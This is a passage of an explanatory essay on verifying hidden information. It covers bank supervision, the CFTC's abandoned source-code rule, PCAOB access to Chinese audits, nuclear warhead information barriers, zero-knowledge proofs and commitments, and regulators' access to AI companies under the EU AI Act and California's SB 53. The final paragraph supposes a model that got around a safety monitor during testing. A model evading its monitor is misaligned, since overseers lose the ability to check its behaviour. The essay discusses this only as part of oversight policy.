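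Publishing the findings might have helped in late 2021, when interest rates were still low and the bank could have sold its bonds without a large loss. By late 2022, publication might only have started the run earlier. It is also unclear how closely people would have read them. The bank's public accounts for 2022 showed about $15 billion of unrealised losses on bonds it intended to keep, nearly as much as its capital, and most depositors stayed until March.

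According to KQED, Barr's review also found that rule changes in 2019 and a shift towards less assertive supervision had let the problems worsen. Randal Quarles had overseen those changes, and Barr took over from him in July 2022, so the conclusion was convenient for Barr. But the Federal Reserve also published some of its confidential letters to the bank, so outsiders could check much of the story, though only because the bank no longer existed.

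### Capture and the new supervisory rules

An examiner who spends years in one bank's offices may come to see its problems as its managers do. This is a form of regulatory capture, in which a regulator ends up serving the industry it oversees. In 2012, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York dismissed Carmen Segarra, an examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs. She said her superiors had pressed her to change a finding that the firm lacked a proper policy on conflicts of interest. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and a judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds.

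Segarra had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, and without the recordings and the lawsuit the public would probably never have heard of the dispute. Her case doesn't prove that capture is common, but a report the New York Fed commissioned in 2009 also described examiners as too deferential to banks and reluctant to speak up. Federal law bars senior examiners, for one year after they leave, from taking a job with a bank they recently examined. That removes one temptation, but outsiders still can't compare what examiners found with what they told the bank to do.

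The Federal Reserve's *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025) has since narrowed what its examiners pursue. According to FindKnowDo's *Fed Changes Supervisory Operating Principles*, examiners may now issue formal findings only for weaknesses that could materially affect a bank's financial condition. If examiners have rated a bank's internal auditors satisfactory, they must rely on those auditors to confirm that the bank has fixed a problem. The Federal Reserve issued revised versions of the statement in April and September 2026.

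Concentrating on material risks is sensible, since examiners can bury an urgent warning under dozens of trivial ones. Relying on a bank's own auditors is riskier, because the bank then does part of the checking itself. The rating condition helps only if supervisors spot bad auditors in time. At Silicon Valley Bank, supervisors first issued a serious finding about internal audit in May 2022, ten months before the bank failed.

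The Federal Reserve also made it easier for large banks to count as "well managed". American Banker's *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* reports that ratings then rose, and that supervisors closed or downgraded some findings to fit the new principles. Michelle Bowman, Barr's successor, said the new framework would reflect banks' strength more accurately, but Barr voted against it. Outsiders can't easily tell who is right because they can't see which banks' ratings or findings changed.

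Proposals from 2026 would relax the secrecy, but mainly for the benefit of banks' business partners. The FDIC's proposal, published in June, would be the first major update to its confidential information rules in about three decades, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDIC Proposes Substantial Overhaul of Confidential Information Regulations* (2026). It would let banks share supervisory information with some professional advisers and possible merger partners without asking first. In August, the OCC proposed allowing similar sharing in six situations, including the hiring of a senior executive.

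The OCC conceded that its existing rules generally put too much weight on confidentiality and that they made it harder for the public to hold the agency accountable. It also proposed to claim ownership only of information in its own possession, and to remove a reference to criminal penalties that had discouraged banks from lawfully sharing information. Ordinary investors would gain little from the proposal. An OCC bulletin (2026) mentions the release of "certain aged" supervisory information, which may interest historians but would come too late to help depositors.

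Supervisors are also starting to take fewer documents away from banks. After the theft of OCC emails made some banks reluctant to send data electronically, the three agencies agreed in July 2026 on a common way to handle highly sensitive material. Orrick's *Federal banking agencies coordinate handling of ‘highly sensitive’ exam materials* (2026) gives network diagrams and detailed security test results as examples. The bank's managers identify documents they consider highly sensitive, and the agencies decide whether to take extra precautions. Examiners may then read the documents at the bank instead of copying them onto government systems, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies issue joint statement on handling of highly sensitive information* (2026).

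Lofchie notes in *Bank Regulators Set Coordinated Approach to Handling Sensitive Information Requested During Examinations* that if examiners need to keep something, a redacted or summary version may be enough. Examiners lose little by keeping only a summary if they have read the original on site, though a summary would be a poor substitute if they had never seen it. A hacker who breaks into the agency's computers will also find less to steal. The agencies promised to tell banks about a serious data breach within 72 hours.

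### How the derivatives regulator gave up on source code

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates American derivatives markets, where computer programs now do most of the trading. Those programs can quickly disrupt markets or cause large losses. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, share prices and stock index futures plunged and recovered within minutes. In 2012, a coding error cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million.

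The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (Regulation AT, 2015) proposed risk controls and other safeguards for automated trading. It would also have required trading firms to keep a repository of their source code. LexBlog explained that any representative of the CFTC or the Justice Department could have inspected the code without a subpoena, under the rule that covers a firm's ordinary business records.

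Regulators wanted the code because trading data shows what a program did but not always why. In "spoofing", for example, a trader misleads others about supply or demand by placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. Honest traders cancel orders too, so a spoofing case depends on intent, which a program's design can reveal. Weeks before the CFTC's proposal, a jury convicted the trader Michael Coscia of spoofing after his programmer testified that Coscia had asked for software that would act "like a decoy". Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, told the CFTC that reconstructing a manipulative program from market data alone was impossible.

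Trading firms replied that the code was their most valuable property and that hackers could steal it from the government. Some argued that the rule was unconstitutional. Others said that regulators would not understand the code, or could not use it to explain a malfunction without the firm's logs of what its system had done. Many firms also used software from outside vendors and could not hand over code they had never seen. But the Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, supported a duty to preserve code and records of changes to it. It objected mainly to the repository and to access without a subpoena.

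The CFTC scaled back its proposal in November 2016. Under the revised version, published by GovInfo, firms would keep their own code, change records and log files for five years. CFTC staff could see them only if the commissioners voted to issue a subpoena or a "special call", a formal demand for information used in market oversight. The CFTC said it might inspect the code at the firm's offices or on computers without a network connection.

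Timothy Massad, the CFTC's chairman, defended the proposal in *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Approval of Supplemental Proposal* (2016). He said the agency had long reviewed valuable secrets, including trading strategies and inventory levels. He also said source code would get more protection than other information, because staff could normally demand records without a vote. He did not want close oversight of human traders while others could "hide behind their machines".

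Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, objected that owners of source code can challenge what the government wants, when and how under a subpoena, but could not under a special call. A special call would be no faster, because both required a vote by the commissioners. The oversight staff would also be free to pass the code to the enforcement division. He also warned that the rule would undermine American objections to China's demands for source code from US technology companies.

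Giancarlo's complaint about security was particularly well founded. The CFTC had said it could inspect code on site or offline, but the proposed rule did not require it to. He suggested writing those protections into the rule and requiring the agency to return the code afterwards. This form of managed access would have been workable and would have placed very little burden on the CFTC. It would have addressed much of the industry's fear of theft, though not his objection about subpoenas.

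In June 2020, a new CFTC majority voted three to two to abandon the proposal (*Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal*, 2020). The commission also decided not to pursue any rule that would force trading firms to reveal source code without a subpoena. Confidentiality was one reason, but firms had also complained about the duty to register and the cost and rigidity of the risk controls.

Later that year, the CFTC adopted three principles for exchanges in place of Regulation AT. They require an exchange to have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, to apply risk controls to every electronic order, and to report significant disruptions to the CFTC. Heath Tarbert, then chairman, argued that exchanges understood these risks better than the regulator did. Rostin Behnam, who dissented, noted that the principles were only three sentences long and seemed to require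 nothing new of exchanges. He recalled that data traffic in one major futures market had reportedly increased tenfold in the autumn of 2019, and thought CFTC rules could have prevented the increase.

Exchanges can deal with many disruptions without seeing any code, for example by cutting off a faulty program that floods the market with messages. But the orders alone may not show whether a program was built to deceive.

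The CFTC can still subpoena source code when it investigates a suspected violation, but it gave up the chance to examine code after an unexplained disruption, before it suspected anyone of breaking the law. It also dropped the proposed requirement that firms preserve their code, along with all the others. That may be the greater loss, because a subpoena cannot recover a version that a firm has already deleted. Keeping the code on a firm's own computers would not have exposed any secrets, and even the hedge funds' association had accepted it.

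### Inspecting the auditors of Chinese companies

Another American regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), got access to secret records after more than a decade of refusals. Congress created it in 2002, after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron, to inspect the firms that audit companies listed in the United States. Its inspectors read an auditor's working papers, such as letters from banks confirming a client's cash, to check whether the auditor did the work properly. Many Chinese companies sold shares in New York, but China did not give inspectors full access to their auditors, arguing that working papers could contain state secrets.

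China could refuse without losing much, because its companies continued to trade in New York. The SEC tried to pressure the auditors. In 2014, an administrative judge ordered a six-month ban on the Chinese affiliates of the four largest accounting networks for withholding documents, but the case ended the next year with fines of $500,000 each. A longer ban might have left hundreds of companies without an auditor, and China's government would have lost less than the companies and their American shareholders.

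In April 2020, Luckin Coffee, a Chinese chain listed in New York, disclosed that staff had invented about $300 million of sales. That December, Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which requires the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if a foreign government obstructs PCAOB inspections of its auditor for three years in a row. In 2021 the PCAOB formally determined that China was obstructing its inspections, which started the three-year count.

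China softened its position in April 2022, according to Orrick (2022), and signed an agreement with the PCAOB that August. The PCAOB (2022) had set three conditions. It had to be able to choose which firms and audits to inspect without consulting the Chinese authorities, see complete working papers and keep copies as needed, and interview anyone involved in an audit.

More than 30 PCAOB staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong testing the agreement. They inspected two firms, KPMG Huazhen and PricewaterhouseCoopers in Hong Kong, and chose types of audit that China had previously withheld, including audits of large state-owned companies. The PCAOB reported that the authorities delivered every document it requested, unredacted, in two batches. It had asked for the first batch halfway through so it could check early whether China would let the papers leave.

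In December 2022, the PCAOB declared that it had complete access, which reset the three-year clock. Gensler, the SEC's chairman, stressed that the declaration concerned only access, not audit quality. In the first inspection reports, published the following May, inspectors described serious deficiencies in seven of the eight audits they had reviewed, so they evidently had enough access to detect problems.

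The working papers were as sensitive in 2022 as in 2012, but refusing to share them now had much more serious consequences. The PCAOB's chair, Erica Williams, said in a statement (PCAOB 2022) that only the leverage created by Congress had made the access possible. She had an interest in praising the law, but the timing supports her claim. The law also made the threat more credible, because the SEC would have had to impose the ban and could not have chosen a fine instead. The CFTC had no comparable leverage over trading firms, which were already in the market and did not need its permission to stay.

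China could also keep some secrets from inspectors by withdrawing companies from American exchanges. Two weeks before it signed the agreement, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and Sinopec, announced that they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. The PCAOB could still ask about their past audits, but it would have no claim to see audits done after they left the American market.

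## Information barriers, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs

American inspectors checked Chinese auditors by reading unredacted papers. No nuclear power would let a foreign inspector read a warhead design this way, because the inspector would still remember it after signing a secrecy agreement. Physicists and cryptographers have therefore devised ways to answer a question about a secret object or file without showing it to the person asking.

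Arms control treaties have mostly avoided the problem by limiting missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large and easy to count. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026, and it never covered short-range warheads or those in storage. To verify a treaty on those, inspectors would have to tell a real warhead from a dummy, and the detectors that can do this also record details of how the warhead is built. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that no state has tried to verify the dismantlement of nuclear weapons under an agreement with another.

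### Three questions about plutonium

Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative* describes a joint effort by the United States, Russia and the IAEA from 1996 to 2002 to place plutonium from weapons under IAEA monitoring indefinitely, even while it was still in classified forms. The agency's usual instruments would have revealed too much about the plutonium.

Experts from the three sides settled on three yes-or-no questions, set out in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001). Does the container hold plutonium? Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1? Is there more plutonium than an agreed minimum? The ratio distinguishes weapons plutonium from the kind in ordinary spent reactor fuel, which contains far more plutonium-240. As of 2001, the experts had not fixed the minimum mass, which they expected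 to vary with the stock of material.

Their instrument would measure neutrons and gamma rays in full detail, work out the answers, and display only yes or no. A device that measures a secret object and shows only an agreed result is called an information barrier. The design left out almost everything that could store or carry data. Nobody could rewrite the software, there were no hard drives, and the measurements were held in memory that was erased when the power went off. The operator had only simple switches. Shielding blocked electromagnetic signals in both directions. If anyone intruded during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cut the power to erase the data.

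Yes-or-no answers protect the secret well, but they also let a host cheat without being caught. If the minimum is 2 kilograms and a component contains 4, the host can remove almost half the plutonium and still pass. Glaser, Barak and Goldston noted in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that once the thresholds are set, the host knows exactly which diversions will go undetected. A lump of weapons plutonium that had never been part of a warhead would also pass. Such a test is adequate if inspectors only need to know that each container adds at least 2 kilograms of weapons plutonium to a monitored store, but not if a treaty counts warheads.

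The initiative ended before anyone used the instrument for a real inspection. Elections changed the leadership in both countries and, according to Shea, the new administrations chose to "end the effort, call it a success, and walk away". Scientists kept working on the technology and demonstrated a prototype in 2009. Shea and Rockwood argue in *Nuclear Disarmament* that the model agreement drafted for the initiative could still be the basis for a new one.

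### A box that both sides have to trust

An information barrier shifts the dispute from the warhead to the device that measures it. The host fears that the device will leak secrets, perhaps through a hidden transmitter or a memory chip that retains data when it should be blank. The inspector fears that the host has rigged the device to show a green light whatever is inside the container. Specialists call the host's check for leaks certification and the inspector's check for tampering authentication.

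The two checks conflict. The box usually stays with the host before an inspection, which gives the host time to alter it. The host would have good reason to stop an inspector from taking it apart afterwards, because the inspector might find traces of classified data. VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* lists instrument authentication among the issues the initiative left unresolved.

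The Trilateral experts gave inspectors a partial way to check the box. It could run in an open mode, which showed the inspector all the data from an unclassified sample, or in a secure mode, which showed only a yes or no. The measuring equipment received no signal indicating which mode was in use, so a box that worked correctly in open mode should have done the same in secure mode. But two American prototypes developed intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when nobody could see the data needed to trace them. There was no suggestion of cheating, but an inspector could not have told such a fault from sabotage. The unclassified samples could also be very different from the real items, so a good result in open mode was only limited evidence that the box would work correctly on those items.

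From 2007, Britain and Norway jointly developed a simple, portable information barrier with a gamma-ray detector and a control unit. Norway has no nuclear weapons, and NORSAR (2012), a Norwegian research institute, explains that letting its inspectors examine a British warhead freely would have breached both countries' obligations under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two countries agreed on one design, and each built a prototype from cheap commercial parts. A green light meant that the material being checked for was present, and a red light meant that it was not.

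The UK government and its partners used cobalt-60 in place of plutonium to avoid handling secrets while developing the information barrier. This let Norwegians work on every part of the system, but tests on cobalt do not establish that it can recognise a weapon. *Investigating the method of UK - Norway initiative Information Barrier* (Reistad, Syed and colleagues, 2019) describes a system that checks for plutonium-239 and its ratio to plutonium-240, much as the Trilateral instrument did.

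Joint construction gives both sides a thorough understanding of the design, but it doesn't prove that the barrier in the inspection room still matches it. The UK government conceded in a presentation that a barrier is "only as good as the level of trust in it". Modern chips are especially hard to check because they can contain millions of components too small for an X-ray to resolve. Some physicists have proposed using computers from the 1980s, which are easier to check.

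Kowitt and colleagues built an information barrier with no digital processor or software. It has about 500 ordinary electrical parts, such as resistors and transistors, which inspectors can X-ray or cut open. The device fires neutrons at an object and times their arrival at a detector two metres away. Slower neutrons have less energy, and uranium-235 absorbs neutrons strongly at certain energies, so the arrival times reveal what the object contains. Only 15 of the parts handle the full signal. The circuit counts the neutrons that arrive within time windows agreed in advance and discards the rest.

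In a test, the team used highly enriched uranium as the genuine item and depleted uranium as the fake. It compared the counts in two windows, one where uranium-235 absorbs neutrons and one where it doesn't. The ratio was 0.37 for the genuine item and 0.48 for the fake, a difference of six times the measurement error. A sheet of uranium of undisclosed thickness stayed in the beam throughout so that the two counts would not reveal how much uranium the object contained.

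This is good evidence that a simple, checkable device can make the measurement. But the test objects were flat plates at opposite extremes of enrichment. The team has not yet tried fakes with the right material in the wrong shape, or worked out how to certify the detector, cables and power supply, any of which someone could tamper with.

Random selection can reduce the remaining suspicion. In one scheme, the inspector supplies several copies of the equipment, and the host keeps two at random and destroys the rest to look for hidden parts. If the inspector rigged two of ten copies, the host would have a one in 45 chance of keeping both. A single rigged copy would survive one time in five. Comparing it with the unaltered copy might expose a false reading, though probably not a hidden transmitter.

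### Comparing warheads without measuring them

In a 2014 paper in Nature, the Princeton physicists Alexander Glaser and Robert Goldston and the computer scientist Boaz Barak proposed a zero-knowledge proof for nuclear warheads, to avoid collecting the secret data at all. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. Cryptographers introduced such proofs in 1985 for mathematical statements.

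Physics World's *Nuclear inspection protocol inspired by game of marbles* explains zero-knowledge proofs with a game. Alice has two cups with the same number of marbles, say 30, and wants to prove that they match without revealing the number. She secretly puts 70 marbles in each of two buckets. Bob decides which cup to empty into which bucket, then counts 100 marbles in each. He could have predicted the 100 before the game started, so he learns only that the cups match.

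When the object is a warhead, neutrons take the place of the marbles. A neutron beam passes through the object, and an array of detectors behind it records how many neutrons get through at each point, like an X-ray image. The detectors are tubes of gel containing tiny droplets that turn into visible bubbles when neutrons strike them. They have no electronics to tamper with, and the bubbles from successive exposures add up, so the host can expose the detectors to neutrons before the inspection.

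*Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, an earlier paper by the same three, gives the rule for this secret preload. If a detector should record N_exp neutrons through a genuine warhead, the host preloads it with N_pre, chosen so that N_pre + N_exp = N_max. Both sides agree on N_max beforehand. With three detectors and an N_max of 100, the sums might look like this:

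| | Detector 1 | Detector 2 | Detector 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret preload | 70 | 45 | 60 |
| Added by a genuine warhead | 30 | 55 | 40 |
| Total for a genuine warhead | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Added by a fake | 30 | 75 | 40 |
| Total for the fake | 100 | 120 | 100 |

A genuine warhead produces a row of readings that are all 100, which does not show its interior. The fake lets too many neutrons through at one point, so the reading there differs from the rest.

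Real counts vary by chance, typically by about the square root of the total. If the expected total is 100, that is about 10 either way, so a reading of 120 might be due to chance. At 1,000, the figure used in the team's simulations, chance variation is only about 32, while the same fake would produce a reading of 1,200. The host's preload has to include the same kind of random variation, or the noise could reveal information.

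The host could still cheat by preloading the detectors to suit the fake, with 25 in the middle detector instead of 45. To prevent this, the inspection also uses a reference warhead, ideally from a deployed missile that the inspector picked. The host brings two sets of preloaded detectors, and the inspector decides at the last moment which set goes behind which object. If the host has preloaded one set to suit the fake, that set has a 50% chance of ending up behind the real warhead, where the middle detector will show 80. After five rounds, the host has a one in 32 chance of escaping detection.

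In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) tested the method at Princeton on an arrangement of aluminium and steel cubes hidden under a metal hood. They used seven detectors and combined ten exposures for a total of about 1,200 bubbles. An identical arrangement gave a flat result, within the expected noise. Three of the four fakes showed up clearly: a mirror image of the original, a version with an extra steel cube and a version with one missing.

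In the remaining fake, an aluminium cube replaced a steel one. The result was suspicious, but a genuine item would produce a result at least that unusual about 1.3% of the time, so inspectors would have needed to repeat the test. Philippe and colleagues also calculated the odds for a larger inspection, in which a host presents nine fakes alongside one real reference. If each mismatched test has a 10% chance of missing the difference, the host escapes detection 19% of the time. The risk of being caught may be enough to deter a government, and repeating the test lowers the host's odds of escaping further.

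A panel at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, had already examined the 2014 proposal. In *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015) liked the inspector's last-minute choice, which gives the inspector some control over a measurement that the host otherwise runs. But they stressed that the test shows only that objects are identical, so if all of them were empty containers, they would all pass. The method therefore depends on the reference being a real warhead. Taking several warheads at random from a large missile field would help, because to cheat, a state would have to put dummies on many of the missiles it relies on for defence.

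The panel also worried about failed tests. A reading that isn't flat exposes part of the preload, which is as secret as the warhead. If the neutron beam failed to switch on, the inspector would see the whole preload. Such exposure may be fair if the host is cheating, but a misaligned container could also expose an honest host's secrets. The panel suggested shuffling the detectors before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector would learn that some readings were wrong but not where. It hadn't established whether the shuffled readings could still reveal secret information.

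The protocol protects the design of a genuine warhead and still lets the inspector reach the finding, provided the reference is authentic. The experiment with cubes shows that the physics works, but nobody has yet shown that it works on a warhead, whose shape and materials are much more complicated.

### Fixing data without showing it

The neutron protocol works because the host has to set the preloads before the inspector chooses. A company can commit to its digital records in a similar way by handing over a short fingerprint of the data, called a commitment, which the records can be checked against later.

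The fingerprint comes from a hash function, a procedure that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, whether the input is a single word or a library. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same one. To commit to a message m, the company picks a long random number r, calculates

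c = H(m, r)

and gives c to the inspector. To open the commitment later, it reveals m and r, and the inspector repeats the calculation.

A good commitment is hiding, meaning nobody can work out m from c, and binding, meaning the company can't later produce a different message that matches c. Hiding requires the random number. If a state committed to a warhead's location without it, and the treaty listed 50 possible locations, the other side could hash all 50 and see which matched.

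A company can commit to many files with a single hash by using a Merkle tree. Suppose a chemical company has 1,024 batch records. It hashes each record together with its own random number, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 512 hashes. After ten rounds of pairing, one hash remains. The company gives this hash, called the root, to the inspector.

The inspector now asks to see record 700. The company hands over the record, its random number and ten other hashes. One of these is the hash of record 699, which was paired with record 700 in the first round. Another covers records 697 and 698 together, the next covers 701 to 704, and so on up to one that covers records 1 to 512. The inspector hashes record 700, combines the result with each of the ten in turn, and checks that the final result equals the root. If it does, record 700 was in the original set. The ten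 hashes take up 320 bytes and reveal nothing about the other 1,023 records. For a million records, the inspector would need only 20 hashes.

Cryptographic commitments would help weapons inspectors who spot-check a chemical company's summary sheets against its batch records, because a company that had already committed to its records could not forge one overnight to fit the summary.

Opening a commitment proves that a company hasn't changed its records since committing to them, but not that the records were true or complete in the first place. A company can commit to a forged record as easily as to a genuine one, or leave a batch out of the hash tree altogether. Inspectors still need something to compare the records with, such as a sample, a supplier's delivery note or a visit to the plant.

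The commitment makes lying harder because the company has to invent all its lies in advance, without knowing what independent evidence the inspector will have. Suppose 5% of the 1,024 records are false and the inspector opens 30 at random. The chance of opening at least one false record is nearly 80%, but the inspector will catch the company only if independent evidence shows that the record is false.

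*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) applies cryptographic commitments to North Korea. A government reluctant to hand over a complete list of its nuclear sites could commit to the list at the start and reveal it one part at a time as negotiations progressed. Inspectors would visit the sites to check that each part was correct, and look for sites missing from the list. The government could keep most of the list secret while the talks were fragile, but could not change it undetected if they went badly.

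### Proving a statement about hidden data

Opening a commitment reveals the record. A company or state can instead use a zero-knowledge proof to prove that the record complies with a rule without revealing it.

A small example with square roots shows how this is possible. Alice claims to know a number whose square leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. Her secret is 10, whose square is 100, or 77 plus 23. She picks another number at random, say 5, and sends Bob its square, 25. Bob then tosses a coin to decide whether to ask for the random number or for the random number multiplied by her secret.

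If he asks for the random number, she sends 5, and he checks that its square is 25. If he asks for the product, she sends 50, and he checks that its square, 2,500, leaves the same remainder when divided by 77 as 25 times 23, which is 575. Both leave 36. Someone who didn't know the secret could rig the opening number to pass either check, but not both, so they would have to guess which question was coming. The chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is less than one in a million.

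Bob never learns the secret, because he sees either a random number or the secret multiplied by a random number he doesn't know. With a number as small as 77, he could find the secret by trying every possibility, so real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long. As in the neutron protocol, Bob can be confident because he makes an unpredictable choice after Alice has committed herself.

Cryptographers have since extended such proofs to almost any calculation. In many of them, the prover sends one short file that anyone can check, instead of exchanging messages with the verifier. The same methods can in principle prove statements about how a developer trained an AI model, although the calculations are much larger.

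*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry, 2025) describes a working prototype for tracking warheads. Each warhead has a "passport" that records every move, repair and change of status. For each new entry, the owner sends the other country a commitment to the entry and a proof that it follows the treaty's rules. The other country can later ask to see particular fields, such as the location, and the owner uses a Merkle tree to reveal only those fields. Each entry also contains a hash of the previous one, so nobody can rewrite the history.

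One rule might require a train journey between two Russian bases to take between 72 and 80 hours. If a blizzard delays the train by a day, Russia can't produce the usual proof that the journey met the rule, because it didn't. Russia has to flag an exception and explain it, and the United States can accept the explanation or raise the matter with a joint commission. On a rented server, each proof took about 33 minutes to create and less than a tenth of a second to check, which is fast enough for a warhead that rarely moves.

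Neither country would trust a hash function chosen by the other, so the system uses an American one and a Russian one and joins the results. Perry writes that a weakness in one would not affect overall security. That is right about forgery, since a forger would have to defeat both functions at once, but anyone who found a way to recover the data from one hash would not need to break the other.

The more serious limitation is that the data itself may be false or incomplete. Perry argues that both countries already keep accurate inventories, because an error could mean losing a nuclear weapon, and that maintaining a fake database alongside the real one would be risky. This is a good reason to believe the entries for declared warheads, but a weaker reason to believe that the inventory includes every warhead, since a government could carefully manage a few on a separate list. Perry accepts that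 a treaty would still need on-site inspections.

### Adding up the exposures of three banks

Sometimes an inspector needs only the total of figures that several companies each keep secret. Before the financial crisis of 2007 to 2009, supervisors could not see how much risk banks and insurers had taken on together, and firms regarded their own positions as trade secrets. Abbe, Khandani and Lo (2011) showed in *Privacy-Preserving Methods for Sharing Financial Risk Exposures* how firms could calculate the total without revealing their individual figures to each other or to a regulator.

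Suppose banks A, B and C have lent $10 billion, $20 billion and $30 billion to property developers. They agree to count like a clock that returns to zero at 100, so 160 becomes 60 and minus 33 becomes 67. Each bank privately sends each of the others a random number between 0 and 99. A sends 47 to B and 82 to C, B sends 15 to A and 63 to C, and C sends 71 to A and 38 to B. Each bank then adds the numbers it received to its secret figure, subtracts the numbers it sent, and publishes the result.

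| Bank | Secret figure | Received | Sent | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 15 + 71 | 47 + 82 | 67 |
| B | 20 | 47 + 38 | 15 + 63 | 27 |
| C | 30 | 82 + 63 | 71 + 38 | 66 |

The published figures add up to 160, which becomes 60 on the clock, matching the $60 billion the banks have lent. Each random number cancels out because one bank added it and another subtracted it. Each published figure looks random on its own. Bank A can't work out B's lending from the 27 that B published, because A never saw the numbers that B and C sent each other.

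The secrecy fails if two of the three banks collude, since they can subtract their own lending from the total and learn the third bank's. In a larger group, all the other banks have to collude to learn one bank's lending.

A supervisor can tell from a total that lending to developers is growing dangerously fast, but not which bank is about to fail. Abbe and colleagues also suggested a concentration index to catch cases like AIG, the insurer that had built up an unusually concentrated position in credit derivatives. Firms can calculate the index by running the procedure twice, once for their exposures and once for the squares of those exposures. Dividing the sum of the squares by the square of the total gives 0.39 for the three banks above. If one bank had lent $56 billion and the others $2 billion each, the total would still be $60 billion, but the index would be 0.87. The supervisor would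 know that one bank was heavily exposed, but would have to send examiners to find out which one.

As with a commitment, the arithmetic does not guarantee that the inputs are true. Abbe and colleagues thought banks would have little reason to lie because nobody would see their individual figures. This is only partly convincing, because a group of banks might want the total to look small to avoid stricter rules, and a false figure is harder to notice inside a sum. Abbe and colleagues accepted that supervisors would still need random examinations and penalties. Banks could also commit to their figures and the random numbers they used, and resident examiners could open some commitments and compare them with the books.

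Abbe and colleagues demonstrated the method on the property loans of Bank of America, JPMorgan and Wells Fargo from 1986 to 2010, using figures that the Federal Reserve had already published. They proposed the method but reported no supervisor using it, and it is uncertain whether any has adopted it since. American bank examiners need it less than most, because they can already demand each bank's figures. It would be more useful to supervisors in different countries who want a combined total but can't legally show each other the data.

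## Access to AI companies under law and by agreement

A company will prove something about hidden data only if the law requires it or the company agrees to. The same is true of simpler kinds of access, such as letting an evaluator test a model or read its training logs. European regulators can now compel AI companies to give a good deal of access, but American regulators mostly can't, so outsiders in the United States depend on what the companies agree to.

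### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act of 2024 includes rules for general-purpose models, which can handle a wide range of tasks such as writing and coding. The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. For models that were on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

Article 91 lets the Commission request a developer's technical documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance. The documentation covers how the developer designed and trained the model, where the data came from and how much computing power the training used. The Commission has to state the purpose of each request, set a deadline and mention the fines for wrong or incomplete answers.

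Article 92 also lets the Commission evaluate the model itself if the documents are not enough to assess compliance, or to investigate a "systemic risk", a danger from the most capable models that could affect the whole EU market. The Commission may appoint independent experts for this. It can request access through the interface that customers' software uses, or through other technical means, including source code.

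Article 92 does not mention weights. The Commission could argue that "technical means" include them, and a developer would probably reply that access through the interface is enough. For many questions the developer would be right, since an evaluator can prompt a model to test whether it gives dangerous advice. But an evaluator with access only to the interface can't confirm that the model being tested is the one customers use.

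The fine for refusing access or supplying false information can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The Commission can also restrict the sale of a model or have the developer withdraw it.

These powers are closer to a drug regulator's than to a weapons inspector's. But unlike a drug company, which needs the regulator's approval before it sells a drug, an AI developer can release a model and wait for questions, so the Commission has to know what to ask.

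Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must keep it secure, and must delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion leaves less for hackers to steal, but it also removes evidence that officials might later want to compare with a newer model. They could still keep a cryptographic fingerprint of what they deleted.

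A developer cannot refuse a request from the Commission on grounds of confidentiality, but Article 78 restricts what officials may do with the secrets it hands over. A developer that considers a request excessive can challenge it in the EU's courts, which then decide what the Commission needs to see. This arrangement is sound in principle, but companies may dispute the meaning of "strictly necessary", and a ruling that takes two years could come after the model has gone out of use.

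The Act also does not apply to research, testing or development before a model goes on the market, so a company that keeps its most capable model for its own staff could argue that the Commission has no right to examine it.

A voluntary code of practice goes somewhat further than the Act. Its signatories, who include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, promise to send the Commission unredacted reports on each model's risks, except where national security law requires redactions. For an American company, that exception could in effect let the US government decide what the Commission sees. The public gets a summary at most. People could try to obtain the full reports under the EU's public access law, which researchers used to get drug companies' study reports, but it is unclear whether the courts would treat AI reports the same way.

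### California lets companies redact first

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and, with each new model, a report summarising their risk assessments.

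The developer may redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing that information, and must keep the unredacted text for five years.

If a developer blacks out a paragraph on how often its model got around a safety monitor, readers might see a note that the passage contains test results and that publishing it would help attackers. They would learn that the evidence exists, which they wouldn't if the company had left the paragraph out, but they couldn't tell whether the explanation was true. Under the five-year rule, somebody might eventually check, as they might have under the abandoned American rule on trading firms' source code.

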